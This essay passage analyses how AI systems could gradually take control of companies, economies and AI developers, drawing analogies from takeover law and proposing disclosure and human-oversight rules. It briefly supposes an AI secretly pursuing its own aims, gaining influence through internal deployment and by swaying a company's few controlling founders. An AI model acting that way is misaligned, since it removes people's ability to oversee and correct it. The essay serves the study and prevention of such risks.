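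The state could also lose some of its power to intervene. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. A government that collected most of its taxes from AI-run companies might be reluctant to restrict them. It could tax their profits and distribute the money, but people would then depend on the government for their income while having less to offer it in return.

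A company can take decisions back from an AI while several suppliers compete and the company still has people who understand its business. Shareholders still elect the directors, who can cancel a contract or switch to another AI supplier. *The Economics of p(doom)*, however, predicts that the handover will be irreversible because AI abilities will grow much faster than human ones. It also argues that one system may come to dominate because software is so easy to copy.

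Countries could also require every company to keep people in charge of certain decisions, so that no company would lose business by doing it. Kulveit and colleagues support rules like this but regard them mostly as stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries without the rule may grow faster.

### Is gaining control through trade different from seizing it?

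Someone could accept that AI systems may end up controlling most of an economy and still deny that this would be wrong. If an AI earned its wealth by selling services that people chose to buy, it took nothing by force, and each customer presumably preferred the service to the money. People object when a thief gets rich but not when a popular shop does, and on this view they should judge an AI by the same standard.

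People could also become much richer while their share of the economy shrank. Suppose people own all of an economy's capital at first, and the total then grows a thousandfold. If people's capital grows at 90% of the overall rate, they end up with about half of the total, which is 500 times what they had. At 70% of the overall rate, their share falls to about 13%, but they still have 126 times as much as before.

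This argument works best for people who own capital. Someone who lives on wages could lose their income through trades between other people that they never agreed to. Even those who did agree might have had little choice, like the manager who has to delegate because competitors already have. Shareholders in a two-stage tender offer also sell voluntarily, although all of them would be better off if nobody sold.

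Under a mandatory bid rule, a new controller must offer to buy the other shareholders' shares, even if it bought its whole stake lawfully from willing sellers. Shareholders who dislike the new controller can then sell and leave. People can't sell their place in an economy, so they have more reason than shareholders to care whether they could later reverse a change in who controls it.

Trade and seizure are therefore morally different, but lawful trade could still leave people unable to take power back. Kulveit and colleagues would count that loss of power as a catastrophe even if people stayed rich, because humanity would no longer decide what the economy was for.

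### The companies that build AI

Control of one AI developer might matter more than control of a hundred manufacturers. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, for example to find software flaws before attackers do. The leading developers are within a few months of each other. If AI greatly sped up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability. Governments might then have to rely on one company's AI to defend them against that same AI.

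Whoever controlled the company could then have more power than most governments. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) adds that outsiders might not notice, because developers can use their most advanced systems internally without releasing them. An AI that secretly pursued its own aims could also gain influence through this internal use, without buying any shares, while it helped to build its successors.

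In February 2025, investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. The nonprofit's board unanimously refused within days. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so Musk's group could not bypass the board with a tender offer or a proxy fight. The bid may still have affected OpenAI's planned restructuring, in which the nonprofit would exchange its control for a stake in the business. A public offer made it harder to put a low price on that control.

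Anthropic, the developer of Claude, listed its shares in November 2026 but kept most of the power from the people who bought them. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company created five classes of common stock and sold only one to the public. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, under the terms filed on 26 October, a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors.

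Someone who bought every share on sale therefore still could not outvote the founders or choose most of the board. This is a stronger defence than a poison pill, which newly elected directors can cancel, but it depends heavily on a few people being trustworthy. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the agreement governing the trust is not public and that the trustees choose their own successors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which will gain power once enough founders leave.

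These terms protect Anthropic against a hostile bidder, but they would protect it much less against an AI that the founders and trustees relied on for advice. Such an AI would have to influence perhaps a dozen people instead of thousands of shareholders. Having so few people in control could also help if something went wrong, since those who recognised the danger could act quickly without waiting for an annual meeting.

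### Could takeover rules be adapted to AI?

Disclosure rules might miss the 30 unrelated firms in the earlier example, whose copies of one AI system vote 30% of a company's shares. A regulator could find such cases by requiring each firm to report which system directs its votes, then adding up the stakes for each system. The firms would not need to know about each other. If one system directed more than 5% of a company's votes, the regulator could publish the total.

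A stricter rule could work automatically, like a poison pill. Once a single AI system directed more than, say, 15% of a company's votes, the excess would not count unless a person decided how to cast it. Another version could follow Indiana's takeover law and require the other shareholders' approval before the excess votes counted. A court struck down the Williams Companies' pill partly because it caught harmless cooperation between investors, so the threshold would need to be set carefully.

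Disclosure rules can change how large investors behave. After the SEC's staff tightened the conditions for using the short disclosure form in February 2025, Vanguard met with 356 companies from April to June, down from 640 a year earlier, according to The Star's *BlackRock, Vanguard trim company meetings under new SEC rules* (2025). BlackRock now states in its guidelines that it does not try to influence control of any company, according to Cooley's *Key Updates in BlackRock’s and Vanguard’s 2026 US Proxy Voting Guidelines* (2026).

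Cleary Gottlieb's *New SEC Staff Guidance on “Passive Investor” Status for Schedule 13G* (2025) predicted that the change would reduce the pressure on managers from their largest shareholders. A similar rule for AI might have its own drawback by discouraging investors from using AI even where it would help them spot a badly run company.

Most published proposals for AI are broader than a share threshold. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much money AI systems spend without supervision and what fraction of major corporate decisions they make. They would also restrict AI ownership of assets and require human oversight of critical decisions. Stix and colleagues want developers to give government agencies information about their most advanced systems before using them internally. This resembles a disclosure threshold based on what a system can do instead of how many shares it directs.

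Planned Obsolescence proposes requiring developers to sell access to any model they use themselves, so that they can't keep a decisive advantage secret. It also proposes that they train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with safeguards to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. Both rules would need an outside body to check compliance. A regulator can use existing records to count an investor's shares, but it would need access to a developer's computers and training methods to check what its models had learned to obey.

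Delegated decisions would be the hardest to measure. If the law required a person to approve every major decision, a company could give one manager 200 AI recommendations to sign in each eight-hour day, leaving less than two and a half minutes for each. The records would show a human decision every time, so a regulator would learn more by checking how often the manager rejected a recommendation and whether the company could operate for a week with the AI switched off.
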